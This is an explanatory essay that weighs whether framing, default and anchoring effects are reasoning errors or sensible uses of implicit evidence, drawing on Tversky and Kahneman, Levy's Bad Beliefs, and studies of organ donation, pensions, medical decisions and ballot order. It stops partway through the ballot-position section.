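# Framing, anchoring and default effects: errors of reasoning or reasonable uses of evidence?

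## Two readings of a bias: an error, or a use of evidence

Framing effects, default effects and anchoring are among the best-known findings in the psychology of judgement and choice. In each, people's answers change with something that looks irrelevant to the question.

In a framing effect, people choose differently depending on how the same thing is described. A shopper may buy yoghurt labelled "95% fat-free" but not the same yoghurt labelled "5% fat". The default effect is the tendency to end up with whichever option applies if one does nothing. If a firm puts 5% of a new employee's salary into a savings plan unless she ticks a box to refuse, she will probably keep saving 5%, while a colleague who has to tick a box to join may never do so. In anchoring, a number someone has already seen pulls their later estimate or valuation towards it. Someone who has just read that the seller of a used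 car wants $9,000 will probably value the car more highly than someone who read $6,000.

The classic view, here called the error account, is that these shifts are failures of rationality. On the rival view, the evidence account, people shift because they reasonably treat the wording, the default or the number as information about which option is better or which answer is true. The two sides agree on most of the experimental results but disagree about what a sensible participant should have done, given what the participant knew.

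### The error account

The error account goes back to Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who were psychologists at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem when they published their most famous paper in 1974. Tversky and Kahneman, in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, proposed that people answer hard questions about probability and quantity with a few mental shortcuts, or heuristics. They described three:

- Representativeness: people judge how likely someone is to belong to a group by how much he resembles its typical member. Steve is shy, tidy and fond of detail, so he must be a librarian, even though there are many more farmers than librarians.
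- Availability: people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Most people think that more English words begin with r than have r as their third letter, because words are easier to search by their first letter. They are wrong.
- Adjustment from an anchor: people start from some number and move away from it, usually not far enough.

An anchor can also come from a person's own partial calculation. Tversky and Kahneman gave one group of high school students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and gave another group the same product written from 1 up to 8. The students had time for only a few multiplications and had to extrapolate from there. The median guess was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending one, both far below the correct answer of 40,320.

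Neither psychologist thought the shortcuts foolish. They compared them to judging distance by how sharply we see an object, which usually works well but goes wrong in fog. The research that grew out of the paper, the heuristics-and-biases programme, concentrates on the cases where shortcuts fail. Researchers usually choose a question for which an accepted rule fixes the right answer, then show that people's answers depart from it in a predictable direction. The charge of error therefore depends on two assumptions, that the rule is the right one and that the experimenter has applied it to all the information participants had. The evidence account mostly disputes the second assumption.

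For beliefs, the rule is Bayes' rule, which fixes how much a piece of evidence should change a person's confidence in a claim. It is easiest to use in terms of odds, meaning the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false (a probability of 70% is odds of 7 to 3):

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the odds.

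Tversky and Kahneman tested people against this rule with short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers. They told some participants that the group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told others the reverse. Each sketch has the same likelihood ratio for both sets of participants, so the odds that it describes an engineer should be (7/3) ÷ (3/7), or about 5.44, times as high for the first set as for the second. The two sets gave nearly the same answers. One sketch, of a married man of 30 called Dick, was designed to give no clue to his profession. Both sets put the chance that Dick was an engineer at 50%, although people who got no sketch correctly answered 70% and 30%.

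The participants' answers can't be justified by assuming that they took Dick's sketch to be informative simply because they were given it. To bring the first set down from 70% to 50%, the sketch would have to favour "lawyer" by 7 to 3, and to bring the second set up from 30% to 50%, it would have to favour "engineer" by 7 to 3. The same sketch can't do both. The only remaining defence is that people who saw a sketch stopped believing it had been chosen at random, which is possible but needs evidence of its own.

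The standard for choices is consistency. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) treated it as generally agreed that rational choices meet some elementary requirements of coherence. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), they ranked four such requirements by how hard they are to reject. Many theorists had given up cancellation, the rule that a chooser should ignore any outcome that will be the same whatever she picks. Transitivity, the rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C, was open to question. Dominance, the rule that one should take an option that is better in some respect and worse in none, seemed essential. So did description invariance, the rule that equivalent descriptions of the same options should lead to the same choice, and this was the one they thought every theorist had accepted.

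By their wording, two descriptions should lead a chooser to the same choice if she herself would, on reflection, regard them as describing the same problem. This holds even when she has not reflected.

Their main illustration is a study by McNeil and colleagues of two treatments for lung cancer. Some respondents saw how many of every 100 patients given surgery or radiation were alive at the end of treatment, after one year and after five years. Others saw how many had died by the same points. Ten in 100 surgery patients died by the end of treatment, against none for radiation, but more surgery patients were alive after five years. Of the 247 people who saw survival figures, 18% preferred radiation, compared with 44% of the 336 who saw deaths. The framing affected experienced physicians as much as it affected clinic patients.

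Breaking the rule can also leave people worse off. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most took the sure gain in the first and the gamble in the second. Together, those choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case. Of the participants, 73% chose the worse pair and 3% the better one. When the experimenters showed people the combined totals, everyone chose the better pair. The problem seems to contain nothing that a participant could have mistaken for advice.

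The best reason to call this irrational, and not just a mismatch between people and a theory, is that people accept the rule they break. Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, reported that respondents who had given conflicting answers to two versions of a problem were typically puzzled when confronted with them. After rereading the problems, they still wanted to give both answers, but they also wanted to be consistent. Kahneman and Tversky compared the effect to a perceptual illusion and concluded that invariance is "normatively essential, intuitively compelling, and psychologically unfeasible".

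Description invariance covers only wording, but the same reasoning extends to defaults and anchors. If switching takes one tick of a pen, a savings rate doesn't become better for the employee by applying automatically, and a number that somebody happened to mention doesn't change what a car is worth.

In a 2017 interview for On Being's *Why We Contradict Ourselves and Confound Each Other*, Kahneman doubted that he and Tversky had ever claimed to show that people are irrational, and said that he disliked the label. He thought no finite mind could satisfy the technical definition of rationality, so failing to satisfy it was no great disgrace. Many readers still concluded that people are irrational, and this report calls that position the error account. In *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality*, a summary of work that largely defends human reasoning, Lieder describes the 1974 paper as having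 "rebutted human rationality".

### Levy's argument

The philosopher Neil Levy (2022) argues in *Bad Beliefs* that people who reject climate science or vaccines are mostly responding sensibly to the evidence they have, and that the problem lies in that evidence. He had set out to write a book that explained false beliefs by lapses in rationality, but changed his mind during the pandemic lockdowns. To defend his view, he has to explain the experiments that seem to show people ignoring evidence altogether, and his treatment of them is the fullest philosophical statement of the evidence account.

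The argument rests on a distinction between two kinds of evidence. First-order evidence bears directly on the question, as a candidate's policies bear on whether to vote for her, or a treatment's results on whether to have it. Higher-order evidence is evidence about evidence, chiefly what other people who may know more seem to think. Levy borrows an example from the philosopher David Christensen. Five friends split a restaurant bill. One works out in his head that each owes $43, and another gets $45. Her answer doesn't show him any mistake in his sum, but it is a good reason to think that one of them is wrong, so he should become less sure of his figure. Levy's short summary of the book uses a political example. A voter knows nothing about the candidates, but a well-informed friend whose values she shares is voting Green, and that alone may be reason enough for her to do the same.

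Philosophers often use the term "higher-order evidence" more narrowly than Levy does. The standard case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* is a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel and then notices that lack of oxygen at her altitude may be impairing her thinking. Her altitude is an equally good reason to doubt her reasoning whichever conclusion she reached, whereas a friend's recommendation favours one side. Dorst (2020), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, notes that writers have used the term for at least two different things. Levy acknowledges that he is stretching it, since a recommendation may replace first-order evidence entirely. He counts a recommendation as higher-order evidence because it shows what the evidence, properly understood, supports. His argument depends less on the label than on the claim that other people's apparent opinions are real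 evidence, which is hard to deny.

His argument begins with what differs between two groups in an experiment. The experimenter holds the options fixed, changes the wording or the default, and concludes that any difference in choices must be a response to something irrelevant. But only the first-order evidence is fixed. Someone chose the wording or the default, and people usually make such choices for a reason. Participants therefore have more evidence, and different evidence, than the experimenter intended to give them.

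Levy next claims that people with little first-order evidence should defer to those who probably have more. He thinks nearly everyone, including scientists, comes to know nearly everything this way. In his view, people defer somewhat selectively, giving more weight to experts and to large numbers of people, and less to anyone with a motive to deceive.

The step that carries most of the weight is the claim that defaults, frames and the order of a list work as implicit recommendations, that is, as advice that people read into how a choice is presented though nobody states it. Levy asks readers to imagine an employment contract whose default is to save 98% of a $60,000 salary. Anyone would think that the person who drew it up was incompetent, which suggests that people ordinarily expect a default to be a reasonable option. In a post for the Oxford Uehiro Centre there is a simple explanation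 of why they would: an option usually becomes the default because most people find it good enough or because experts chose it. With frames, the thought is that someone who thinks well of a team will tend to mention its success rate, and someone who doesn't will mention its failures. With order, it is that news programmes lead with the most important story, and a person listing ten good restaurants tends to start with the best. (Levy applies this to candidates at the top of a ballot paper too.)

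If all that is right, following the cue is no more irrational than following a friend's advice about where to eat. We don't call a diner irrational because she would have gone to the other restaurant had her friend recommended it, even though the recommendation doesn't change the food at either place. Advice is decisive only for people who lack better evidence, so the diner will ignore her friend if she knows that the restaurant has just failed a health inspection.

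One experiment that Levy discusses shows why this reading is appealing and why it is hard to test. Aberegg, Haponik and Terry asked lung specialists whether they would order a CT scan for a patient. In one group, 54% ordered it. In the other, the specialists learned that a colleague had already ordered the scan but nobody had yet carried it out, and 71% would have let it go ahead. The experimenters thought that the existing order should have been irrelevant. Levy replies that the first group's near-even split shows this was a close call, and that in a close call another doctor's decision should count. He seems right about what the specialists ought to have done, but that doesn't show why they did it. Doctors who disliked undoing something already under way would have produced the same figures. Separating the two explanations would require a third group who learn that the order was a clerical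 mistake.

Levy also makes a stronger claim than some other defenders of human judgement, and it matters for testing. Gerd Gigerenzer and others call a habit "ecologically rational" when it reliably gets good results in the environment where people use it, whatever the reason. Levy points out that throwing dice would qualify, if a kindly God arranged for the dice to pick good investments. He wants more than that for defaults and frames. People who follow them are, in his view, responding to evidence as evidence and giving it roughly the weight it deserves. In his phrase, they are "rationally rational". (Others dispute this, and the practical stakes are high, because governments and firms use the same cues to steer people's choices, a practice known as nudging.)

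### How far a cue should move someone

If people are responding to evidence, Bayes' rule determines how strongly they should respond. Tversky and Kahneman used the same rule to argue that people's judgments are biased. Suppose an adviser who picks the better of two options 70% of the time, whichever it is, recommends A over B. The likelihood ratio is 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or 7 to 3, in favor of A.

An undecided person starts at odds of 1 to 1 and ends at 7 to 3, a 70% probability that A is better. Someone with good reason to favour B, who gives A only a 10% chance, starts at odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 7/3 gives 7 to 27, or about 21%. The same advice has moved the undecided person 20 points and the informed person about 11. The undecided person now picks A, but the informed person still picks B.

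| The person's confidence in A before the advice | After advice from someone who is right 70% of the time | After a cue the person knows to be random |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 50% |
| 40% | 61% | 40% |
| 30% | 50% | 30% |
| 10% | 21% | 10% |

The advice can turn a person from B to A only if she started out between 30% and 50% confident that A was better. In general, an adviser can overturn an opinion only if the person's confidence in it is lower than the adviser's rate of being right. A weak cue, such as one that points to the better option 55% of the time, should change hardly anyone's choice unless they were close to indifferent. So a large effect on choices needs either many people near indifference or a cue that people have reason to trust.

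This assumes that the adviser knows something the person hasn't already taken into account. If both have only read the same leaflet, the advice should count for less.

A cue that the person knows to be random, such as a coin toss, has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's opinion, however little they know. But if a participant thinks there is an even chance that the experimenter's supposedly random cue really comes from the 70% adviser, the likelihood ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.4, and an undecided person should move to 60%. Some movement after a random cue is therefore compatible with good reasoning if the person really doubts that the cue was random.

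Three predictions follow, and any framing, default or anchoring effect has to fit them if the evidence account is to explain it:

- The cue must normally be informative. In ordinary life, defaults have to be better than average options, or speakers who choose favourable words have to know something favourable. The cue may still mislead in a particular case. Levy compares a tourist who gets lost because pranksters have altered his map, and whose reasoning is beyond criticism.
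- The cue must matter most to the ill-informed, and fade as people's own first-order evidence gets stronger.
- The cue must lose its force when people know it to be random, or know that whoever set it had no knowledge of the matter.

These are not equally good at telling the two accounts apart. The error account would also lead us to expect that a cue matters most to the ill-informed, since people who know the answer don't need a shortcut. Both accounts can also fairly explain the finding that such cues have more influence on people who are tired, stressed or doing two things at once. Critics of human reasoning often cite this finding as a sign of mental laziness, while Levy answers that a distracted person is temporarily less expert and should rely more on others.

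The prediction about random cues is much riskier for the evidence account. Someone who follows defaults or numbers out of habit, even a habit that usually serves her well, may keep following them when she knows they mean nothing, but someone who follows them as evidence should stop. Tversky and Kahneman had already found reason to doubt that people do stop. An uninformative sketch of a man named Dick led people to neglect proportions they had understood, and in an anchoring experiment, numbers from a wheel of fortune influenced people's estimates.

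An effect that fails these tests could still be defended in two other ways. According to Lieder and colleagues' theory of resource rationality, a person reasons well if she makes the best use of limited time and mental capacity, even when her answer is inaccurate. The second defence is that a person's preferences may be incomplete. If her values don't rank two options as better, worse or exactly equal, she makes no mistake in letting the wording or the default decide between them.

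## Defaults in organ donation and workplace pensions

Defaults are a good first test of these predictions because their effects are often large and an experimenter can change the default without changing the options. The best-known case is organ donation. *Defaults and Donation Decisions* (Johnson and Goldstein, 2004) described an online experiment in which 161 people imagined they had just moved to a new state. Some read that the state treats nobody as a donor unless they sign up (an opt-in default), and others that it treats everybody as a donor unless they object (an opt-out default). Both groups could confirm or change their status with a click. A third group had to choose without a default. In the opt-in group 42% chose to be donors, compared with 82% in the opt-out group and 79% in the group with no default.

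Those figures were rough, because each group had only 50 or 60 people. In *Defaults versus framing*, Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with nearly 500 people in each group and again found an effect, but a much smaller one.

| Share choosing to be donors | Opt-in | No default | Opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and Goldstein | 42% | 79% | 82% |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues | 62.5% | 69.7% | 73.5% |

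The gap between opt-in and opt-out shrank from 40 points in the original study to 11 in the replication, and the two defaults contributed to it more equally. In the original, the opt-out default raised the rate by 3 points compared with having no default, while the opt-in default lowered it by 37. Such a large difference is odd if defaults work as recommendations. In the replication, the two defaults shifted the rate by about 4 and 7 points.

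The smaller effect is also easier for the evidence account to explain, because advice normally changes only weakly held opinions. For a default to move 40% of respondents by acting as advice, a great many people would have to be close to indifferent about what happens to their own organs, whereas an 11% effect would require this of only one person in nine.

In a second test by Chandrashekar and colleagues, the default made no overall difference. The respondents, who came from a website where people do small tasks for pay, decided whether they wanted to hear about further health surveys. Of those with an opt-in default, 61.1% agreed, and of those with an opt-out default, 60.5%. People who take surveys for money probably know whether they want more of them, so a cue ought to do little. (Half the versions asked the question in the negative, which may have confused people. In the versions with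 plain wording, 93.1% agreed under the opt-out default and 88.6% under the opt-in default, still a gap of less than five points.)

Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries. In the four where people had to register to become donors, the share of the population counted as consenting ranged from 4% in Denmark to 28% in the Netherlands. In the seven that presumed consent, it ranged from 86% in Sweden to nearly 100% in Austria. Writers on nudging often cite this comparison, but it is weak evidence about how people reason. Austrians were counted as consenting unless they had opted out, even if they had never heard of the rule, and those who did not know about it could not have been following it as advice.

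Actual donations differ far less. After adjusting for transplant infrastructure, education and religion, Johnson and Goldstein estimated 16.4 donors per million people under presumed consent and 14.1 without it, a rise of about 16%. Relatives may object to a donation, and doctors may hesitate to rely on a default. *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019), a review of the policy, treats presumed consent as one factor among many and stresses investment in hospitals' capacity to procure organs.

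Defaults also affect choices where money is at stake. When New Jersey and Pennsylvania began offering drivers a cheaper car insurance policy with a limited right to sue, New Jersey made the limited right the default and Pennsylvania made the full right the default. Johnson and Goldstein report that 79% of New Jersey drivers ended up with the limited right and 70% of Pennsylvania drivers with the full right. In a hypothetical version of the choice, 53% of people chose the full right when it was the default and 23% when it was not.

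The case with the most influence on policy is a company pension plan. Many American workers have a 401(k), a plan run by the employer in which each employee decides what share of pay to save. The usual default was to save nothing. One company began enrolling new staff at 3% of pay unless they opted out, and Madrian and Shea studied the results in *The Power of Suggestion* (2001). According to Johnson and Goldstein's summary, the share of new employees saving anything rose from 31% to 86%.

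The new default also reduced the number of people who saved more than 3%. Employers often match contributions up to about 6% of pay. If the employer adds 50 cents to each dollar, someone earning $40,000 who saves 3% instead of 6% gives up $600 a year in matching contributions. So the default led some people to save who would otherwise have saved nothing, but it also led others to save less than they would probably have chosen.

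### Effort, inertia, loss aversion and advice

Johnson and Goldstein offered three explanations for such effects, and studies of pensions suggest a fourth.

One explanation for default effects is effort. Changing a status can mean finding a form, posting it and making phone calls. Deciding also takes effort, and deciding about organ donation is unpleasant because it means thinking about one's own death. When Virginia required people to state a choice about donation, more than 24% declined to give one. Physical effort can explain a good deal of the gap between European countries, but very little of the effect in an online experiment where switching takes a click. It also can't fully explain the insurance result, since a 30-point gap remained in the version with no paperwork.

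Inertia is different, though people often use the two words interchangeably. An employee may be quite sure that the form is worth filling in and still never do it. The usual explanation is present bias, the extra weight people give to immediate burdens. Half an hour of paperwork seems worse today than it would next month, so she puts it off, and next month she faces the same choice.

Loss aversion is the tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size. Respondents told Johnson and Goldstein that being a donor would bring them satisfaction, but many were also troubled by the thought of a body no longer intact. Someone might value the satisfaction at 10 and the discomfort at 8, and count losses double. If she starts as a non-donor, becoming a donor would mean gaining 10 and losing 8, which feels like 16, so she remains a non-donor. If she starts as a donor, opting out would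 rid her of the 8 but lose her the 10, which feels like 20, so she remains a donor. Her choice depends on her starting point even though her values are the same in both cases.

The last explanation, implicit recommendation, is the one that the evidence account needs.

Whether sticking with the default is irrational depends on which of these explanations applies. Someone who skips a tedious form because little depends on it, or who treats the default as advice from an employer that knows more about pensions than she does, has made no mistake. Someone who means to fill in the form but puts it off for five years has failed by her own standards. Someone whose view of donation reverses when the default changes is doing something very similar to violating description invariance.

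Madrian and Shea attributed the effect of the default to both inertia and advice, and inertia cannot explain one of their findings. Employees who had joined the company before it introduced automatic enrolment still had to enrol for themselves. Those who enrolled after the change were more likely to choose the fund the company had picked for newcomers than those who had enrolled earlier. These later enrollees had already made the effort of filling in the form, so they seem to have copied what the company was doing for others.

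This is probably the best evidence in the pension literature that employees treat a default as an implicit recommendation. But it concerns the choice between investment funds, where most employees know very little and have reason to think that the company has taken advice, so the 3% contribution rate may not have worked in the same way. An employee who knew that the company matched contributions up to 6% had good first-order evidence that 3% was too low, and on the evidence account we would expect her to save more.

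### Do people take defaults as advice?

In *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults*, McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006) tested the idea directly with four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving.

A default can convey advice only if the person who sets it tends to choose the option she favours and the person who meets it infers her preference from that choice. In the first experiment, participants acting as policymakers chose a default for organ donation and gave their own opinions about donation. Those who were more favourable to donation were more likely to make it the default. In the second, other participants learned which default some policymakers had chosen. When asked what those policymakers thought, they inferred that the ones who made people donors by default were keener on donation. In the third, which concerned retirement plans, participants again inferred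 from the default what the people who chose it thought employees ought to do.

Together these experiments support the evidence account's first prediction, that the cue is normally informative, and show that people can interpret it. But people can infer a recommendation from a default without following it, just as they can tell which car a dealer wants to sell them without buying it.

The fourth experiment is more direct evidence, because McKenzie and colleagues asked people why they went along with a default. Of those who did, 30% said they saw it as a recommendation, and 65% cited effort.

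So some people do treat a default as advice and know that they do. But the 30% who gave this reason are weak support for the view that it is the main explanation, since 65% cited effort. If people shade their answers at all, the 65% is probably too low, because "I thought the company was recommending it" sounds better than "I couldn't be bothered".

There are two reasons not to treat the figures as shares of the default effect. First, some people who took the default would have chosen the same option anyway, and their reasons don't explain why the default moved the others. Second, ease and trust in the default can depend on each other. Accepting a default saves effort only if the default is likely to be tolerable. Nobody would accept Levy's imaginary contract, which puts 98% of pay into savings, just to avoid the trouble of changing it. A person who says she took the default because it was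 easy may have assumed, without thinking about it, that a sensible person had set it.

This partly supports the evidence account. On this view, she goes along with the default only if she trusts it, but her motive is still to avoid work. Levy's claim that people respond to the default as evidence is stronger.

A cleaner test would change people's opinion of whoever set the default. Brown and Krishna (2004) did something similar in *The Skeptical Shopper*. They argued that shoppers ask themselves why a seller chose a particular default, and that the default's effect should therefore depend on the answer. In two experiments, the size and even the direction of the effect changed with how shoppers interpreted the seller's motives. Effort can't explain this, because switching is equally easy whatever shoppers think of the seller. The result fits the third prediction of the evidence account, that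 a cue has less influence when people stop trusting its source. It is less clear whether the result applies to employers or states, whose motives people have less reason to suspect and may never think about.

### Do the people who set defaults mean anything by them?

A default can be advice only if someone is giving it. A dispute about this began with Zlatev, Daniels and colleagues' *Default neglect in attempts at social influence* (2017). In their basic game, as Stanford Graduate School of Business' *The Power of Doing Nothing* describes it, one player, the choice architect, tries to get a second player to pick a target option from two. Before the second player sees anything, the choice architect decides which option will be the default. Anyone who understood defaults would always choose the target option.

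"Default neglect in attempts at social influence" reports that only 50.8% of participants set an option as the default when asked to steer others toward it, about the rate expected by chance. The 2,844 participants, in 11 samples, included managers and students of law, business and medicine. Practice and feedback did not lead to systematic improvement, and most participants did not believe that defaults have an effect on average.

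If people set defaults like this in ordinary life, defaults carry almost no information. The likelihood ratio would be 50.8 ÷ 49.2, or about 1.03. An undecided person who saw such a default should raise their confidence in the option from 50% to 50.8%, which is far too little to explain any of the effects described above.

Jung, Sun and Nelson (2018) disagreed in a reply titled *People can recognize, learn, and apply default effects in social influence*. Zlatev and colleagues answered that default neglect, the failure to take account of a default's influence, persisted. McKenzie, Leong and Sher (2021) then reported in *Default sensitivity in attempts at social influence* that people choosing a default for others did take account of its influence. People's choices in such games evidently depend a good deal on how the experimenter sets them up.

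The evidence account does not require choice architects to do well in this game, however. The game measures whether people use defaults to persuade, and a default can be informative even if nobody uses it that way. A personnel manager who has never heard of the default effect may still choose 3% because she thinks it is a sensible amount for most people. Participants in McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein's first experiment did something similar when they played policymakers and chose defaults that matched their own views. Real policymakers may not do the same, because they also have budgets to keep to and sometimes benefit when people make the wrong choice.

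In *Communicating through Defaults*, Altmann, Falk and Grunewald tested how such interests affect the use of defaults. One person set a default for another, and the researchers varied how closely the two people's interests aligned. When interests were aligned, setters used the default to pass on what they knew, and the others tended to follow it. As interests diverged, people followed the default less. People who treat defaults as messages should behave this way. However, the experiment was designed to make communication possible, with a setter who plainly knew something and a decision-maker who knew that she did. It shows that people can use defaults sensibly as evidence under such conditions, but it does not show how often new employees think about their employer's defaults in this way.

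### The lung specialists' scan

Levy illustrates his argument with a study of lung specialists that included two other cases, which he could have used as a test. Aberegg, Haponik and Terry (2005), in *Omission bias and decision making in pulmonary and critical care medicine*, sent a questionnaire to 500 specialists, of whom 125 answered. In the scan case, the patient probably did not have a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, and the doctor had to choose between discharging the patient and continuing the investigation. Of those starting from scratch, 53% chose to continue (Levy gives 54%). Of those told that someone had already ordered the scan, 71% let it go ahead and 29% cancelled it.

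If a colleague's opinion should count in a close call, as Levy argues, the size of the effect is reasonable. With no existing order, 47% of doctors would have sent the patient home. The order changed the minds of 18 in every 47 of those doctors, or about 38%. If another specialist's judgement is right 70% of the time, it should change the minds of doctors who were less than 70% confident that the patient should go home. The case divided doctors almost evenly, so it is plausible that 38% of those who favoured sending the patient home were less than 70% confident.

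The experimenters, however, regarded continuing as the worse choice in this case. They attributed the result to status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, and to omission bias, a preference for doing nothing even when acting would lead to a better outcome. On their account, a doctor who would not have ordered the scan leaves it in place because she would have to cancel it herself.

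The other two cases let us compare these readings. *Omission Bias Influences the Medical Decisions of Pulmonary Specialists* (Aberegg and Terry, 2004), an earlier summary of the results, describes the cases more clearly. In the second case the patient was in shock, and the specialists had to decide whether to place a central venous catheter (a tube into a large vein) as well as giving drugs to raise blood pressure. When the drugs had already been started, so that the doctor could leave things as they were, 71% chose not to place the catheter, compared with 50% in the other version. This difference too could be due to deference to a colleague who had started the drugs and had not thought a catheter necessary.

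The third case is harder for Levy to explain. Specialists read about a new study suggesting that a routine but unproven treatment did harm, and were asked whether they would use it. The patient was already receiving the treatment in one version but not in the other. This time, neither version let the doctor keep things as they were by doing nothing. About half the specialists chose the treatment in each version (50% where it had already begun and 55% where it had not). Aberegg and Terry concluded that the status quo had no effect of its own once separated from the difference between acting and not acting.

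A patient's current treatment is a sign that some doctor thought it worth giving, just as an existing order is a sign that some doctor thought the scan worth doing. The near-even split suggests that this was also a close call, so by Levy's own argument a colleague's decision should have tipped the balance, but it didn't. He could fairly answer that the earlier doctor might not have known about the new study, which would make her decision weaker evidence.

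The sample is also too small to be conclusive. With about 60 doctors in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 18 points either way, and the result in the scan case only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048). Still, the differences between the cases favour the experimenters' reading, because the doctors' choices shifted in the two cases where they could leave something in place by doing nothing, but not in the one where they couldn't.

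### Advice and inertia outside the laboratory

Most real defaults combine advice with inertia, and very few studies have separated their effects. Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018) made the most thorough attempt in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, a study at the Afghan mobile-phone company Roshan. They randomly assigned employees to different versions of a salary-linked savings account, enrolling some automatically unless they opted out and requiring others to sign up. Automatic enrolment raised participation by 40 percentage points, as much as an employer contribution of 50 cents per dollar saved.

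The researchers then added treatments to separate the possible explanations. They concluded that the effect came largely from present bias and the mental effort of working through different savings plans. If so, implicit recommendation played a minor part at most. One could argue, as with the fourth experiment by McKenzie and colleagues, that an employee would skip that effort only if she trusted the company to have chosen a reasonable default. But such general trust would support almost any default that wasn't absurd.

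One of their results suggests that the default taught people something. Employees who started out in the scheme became more favourable to saving and were more likely to choose to save after the study ended. They may have taken the default as advice, or found that they could manage on a little less each month, and either would be a reasonable way to learn.

The economist Taha Choukhmane found less evidence of learning from defaults in American and British pension data. In *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, he reports that employees who have to enrol themselves start later but make up much of the difference over the following years. In Britain, workers who had been automatically enrolled in one job tended to save less in the next if they had to enrol themselves. If they had taken the first employer's default as good advice about how much to save, one would expect them to keep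 following it. They behaved more like people who knew roughly how much they wanted to save over a lifetime and adjusted for what they had already saved.

Choukhmane can account for this behaviour by assuming that employees would give up a few hundred dollars to avoid the nuisance of changing their contribution, with no need for any implicit recommendation. This supports the view that the employees are rational, though it isn't the defence that Levy offers. Staying at the default for a year or two costs little if they can catch up later, so those who do it need not be making a serious mistake. Most appear to lose only a modest amount by saving themselves the trouble.

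The strongest support for implicit recommendation in the wider literature comes from *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019), which combined 58 studies and found that opt-out defaults raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average. The effect varied widely. It was larger in consumer choices than in environmental ones. It was also larger when the default looked like an endorsement by the person who set it, as the evidence account predicts, and when it looked like the existing state of affairs, which fits loss aversion.

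This shows that endorsement probably matters, but not how much. Endorsement was not randomly assigned across the 58 studies, and those with more of it may have differed in other ways, such as how much people cared about the choice. The average effect is probably also too high, because journals prefer striking results. *Increasing Organ Donor Registration as a Means to Increase Transplantation* (Kessler and Roth, 2025) cites a comparison by DellaVigna and Linos, in which nudges of all kinds had an average effect of 8.7 percentage points in academic journals and 1.4 in trials by two large American nudge units.

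Kessler and Roth studied real organ donation decisions instead of imagined ones. They connected their experiment to the Massachusetts donor registry, so anyone who agreed to register became a registered donor. Half of the 1,043 participants saw an opt-in question, with a box to tick if they wanted to register. The rest had to choose between "yes" and "no". The same comparison had produced a 37-point gap in Johnson and Goldstein's experiment. Kessler and Roth mention two reasons why one might expect a gap. The opt-in question may suggest that policymakers recommend not being a donor, and people can skip it to avoid thinking about death.

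They found no clear gap. Among the 377 people who were not yet donors, those who had to answer yes or no registered 2 to 4 percentage points less often than the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a modest effect like the 7 points that Chandrashekar and colleagues found for the same comparison. Kessler and Roth therefore also collected records from motor vehicle offices, where most Americans register. California and New York had changed from an opt-in question to a yes/no question, and Hawaii had made the opposite change. Comparing the three states together with states that kept their question, they estimated that the yes/no question lowered registration by a tenth of a percentage point. Registration in New York and Hawaii may already have been following a different trend from other states before the change, so the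 estimates for those two are less certain, but nothing in the records resembles the old result.

In this comparison, there is almost nothing for implicit recommendation to explain. People who have already made up their minds have less use for a cue, and everyone in the Massachusetts experiment had a licence or identity card and so had already had the chance to register. But their minds were not very firmly made up, because 27% of the unregistered participants signed up when asked again, while fewer than 1% of the registered ones withdrew. Kessler and Roth point out that participants might reasonably have guessed that the researchers wanted them to register. If so, the experiment did contain an implicit recommendation, but it came from being asked, which was the same in both groups.

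Plain information seems to have had more effect than the form of the question. Participants who also saw a list of the organs a donor can give were about 12 percentage points more likely to register, though the estimate is imprecise. They also thought a single donor could save more lives, 12.6 on average against 9.6 among those who did not see the list. This is how one would hope people with unsettled preferences would respond to first-order evidence.

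Kessler and Roth could not test the opt-out default that Johnson and Goldstein had found so powerful, because American law requires a person to state that they want to be a donor. Their results are therefore evidence against a large effect from removing an opt-in default, but they are not evidence about what would happen if a state presumed consent.

In a separate experiment, 803 people considered what relatives should do when someone has died without registering as a donor. If the dead person had left an opt-in box blank, 38% thought the relatives should donate the organs, compared with 27% if the person had answered "no" to a yes/no question. These respondents correctly took into account how the state had put the question, treating a blank box as weaker evidence of the person's wishes than a refusal. Their answers were hypothetical, and they were judging someone else's choice.

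## Candidates listed first on a ballot

Californian officials draw the order of candidates on the ballot by lot, but the candidate at the top still tends to get more votes than she would have got further down. This is a harder case for the evidence account than any default. An employer chooses a default savings rate, so employees can reasonably wonder why it chose that rate, whereas a candidate's position on the ballot carries no information about her, and voters could find that out.

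### How large the advantage is

*Ballot position effects* (Darcy and McAllister, 1990) reviewed the early research on this effect and concluded that much of it was methodologically flawed or ignored competing explanations. One problem is that many places list incumbents or the larger parties first, and those candidates would do well anywhere on the ballot. California listed incumbents first in most statewide races until 1975, when its Supreme Court struck down the rule.

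The state now draws the letters of the alphabet in random order and uses that order to list the names in the first of 80 districts. In each later district, the top name moves to the bottom. In a race with five candidates, each candidate is therefore listed first in 16 districts, and researchers can compare the candidate's share of the vote there with their share in the other 64.

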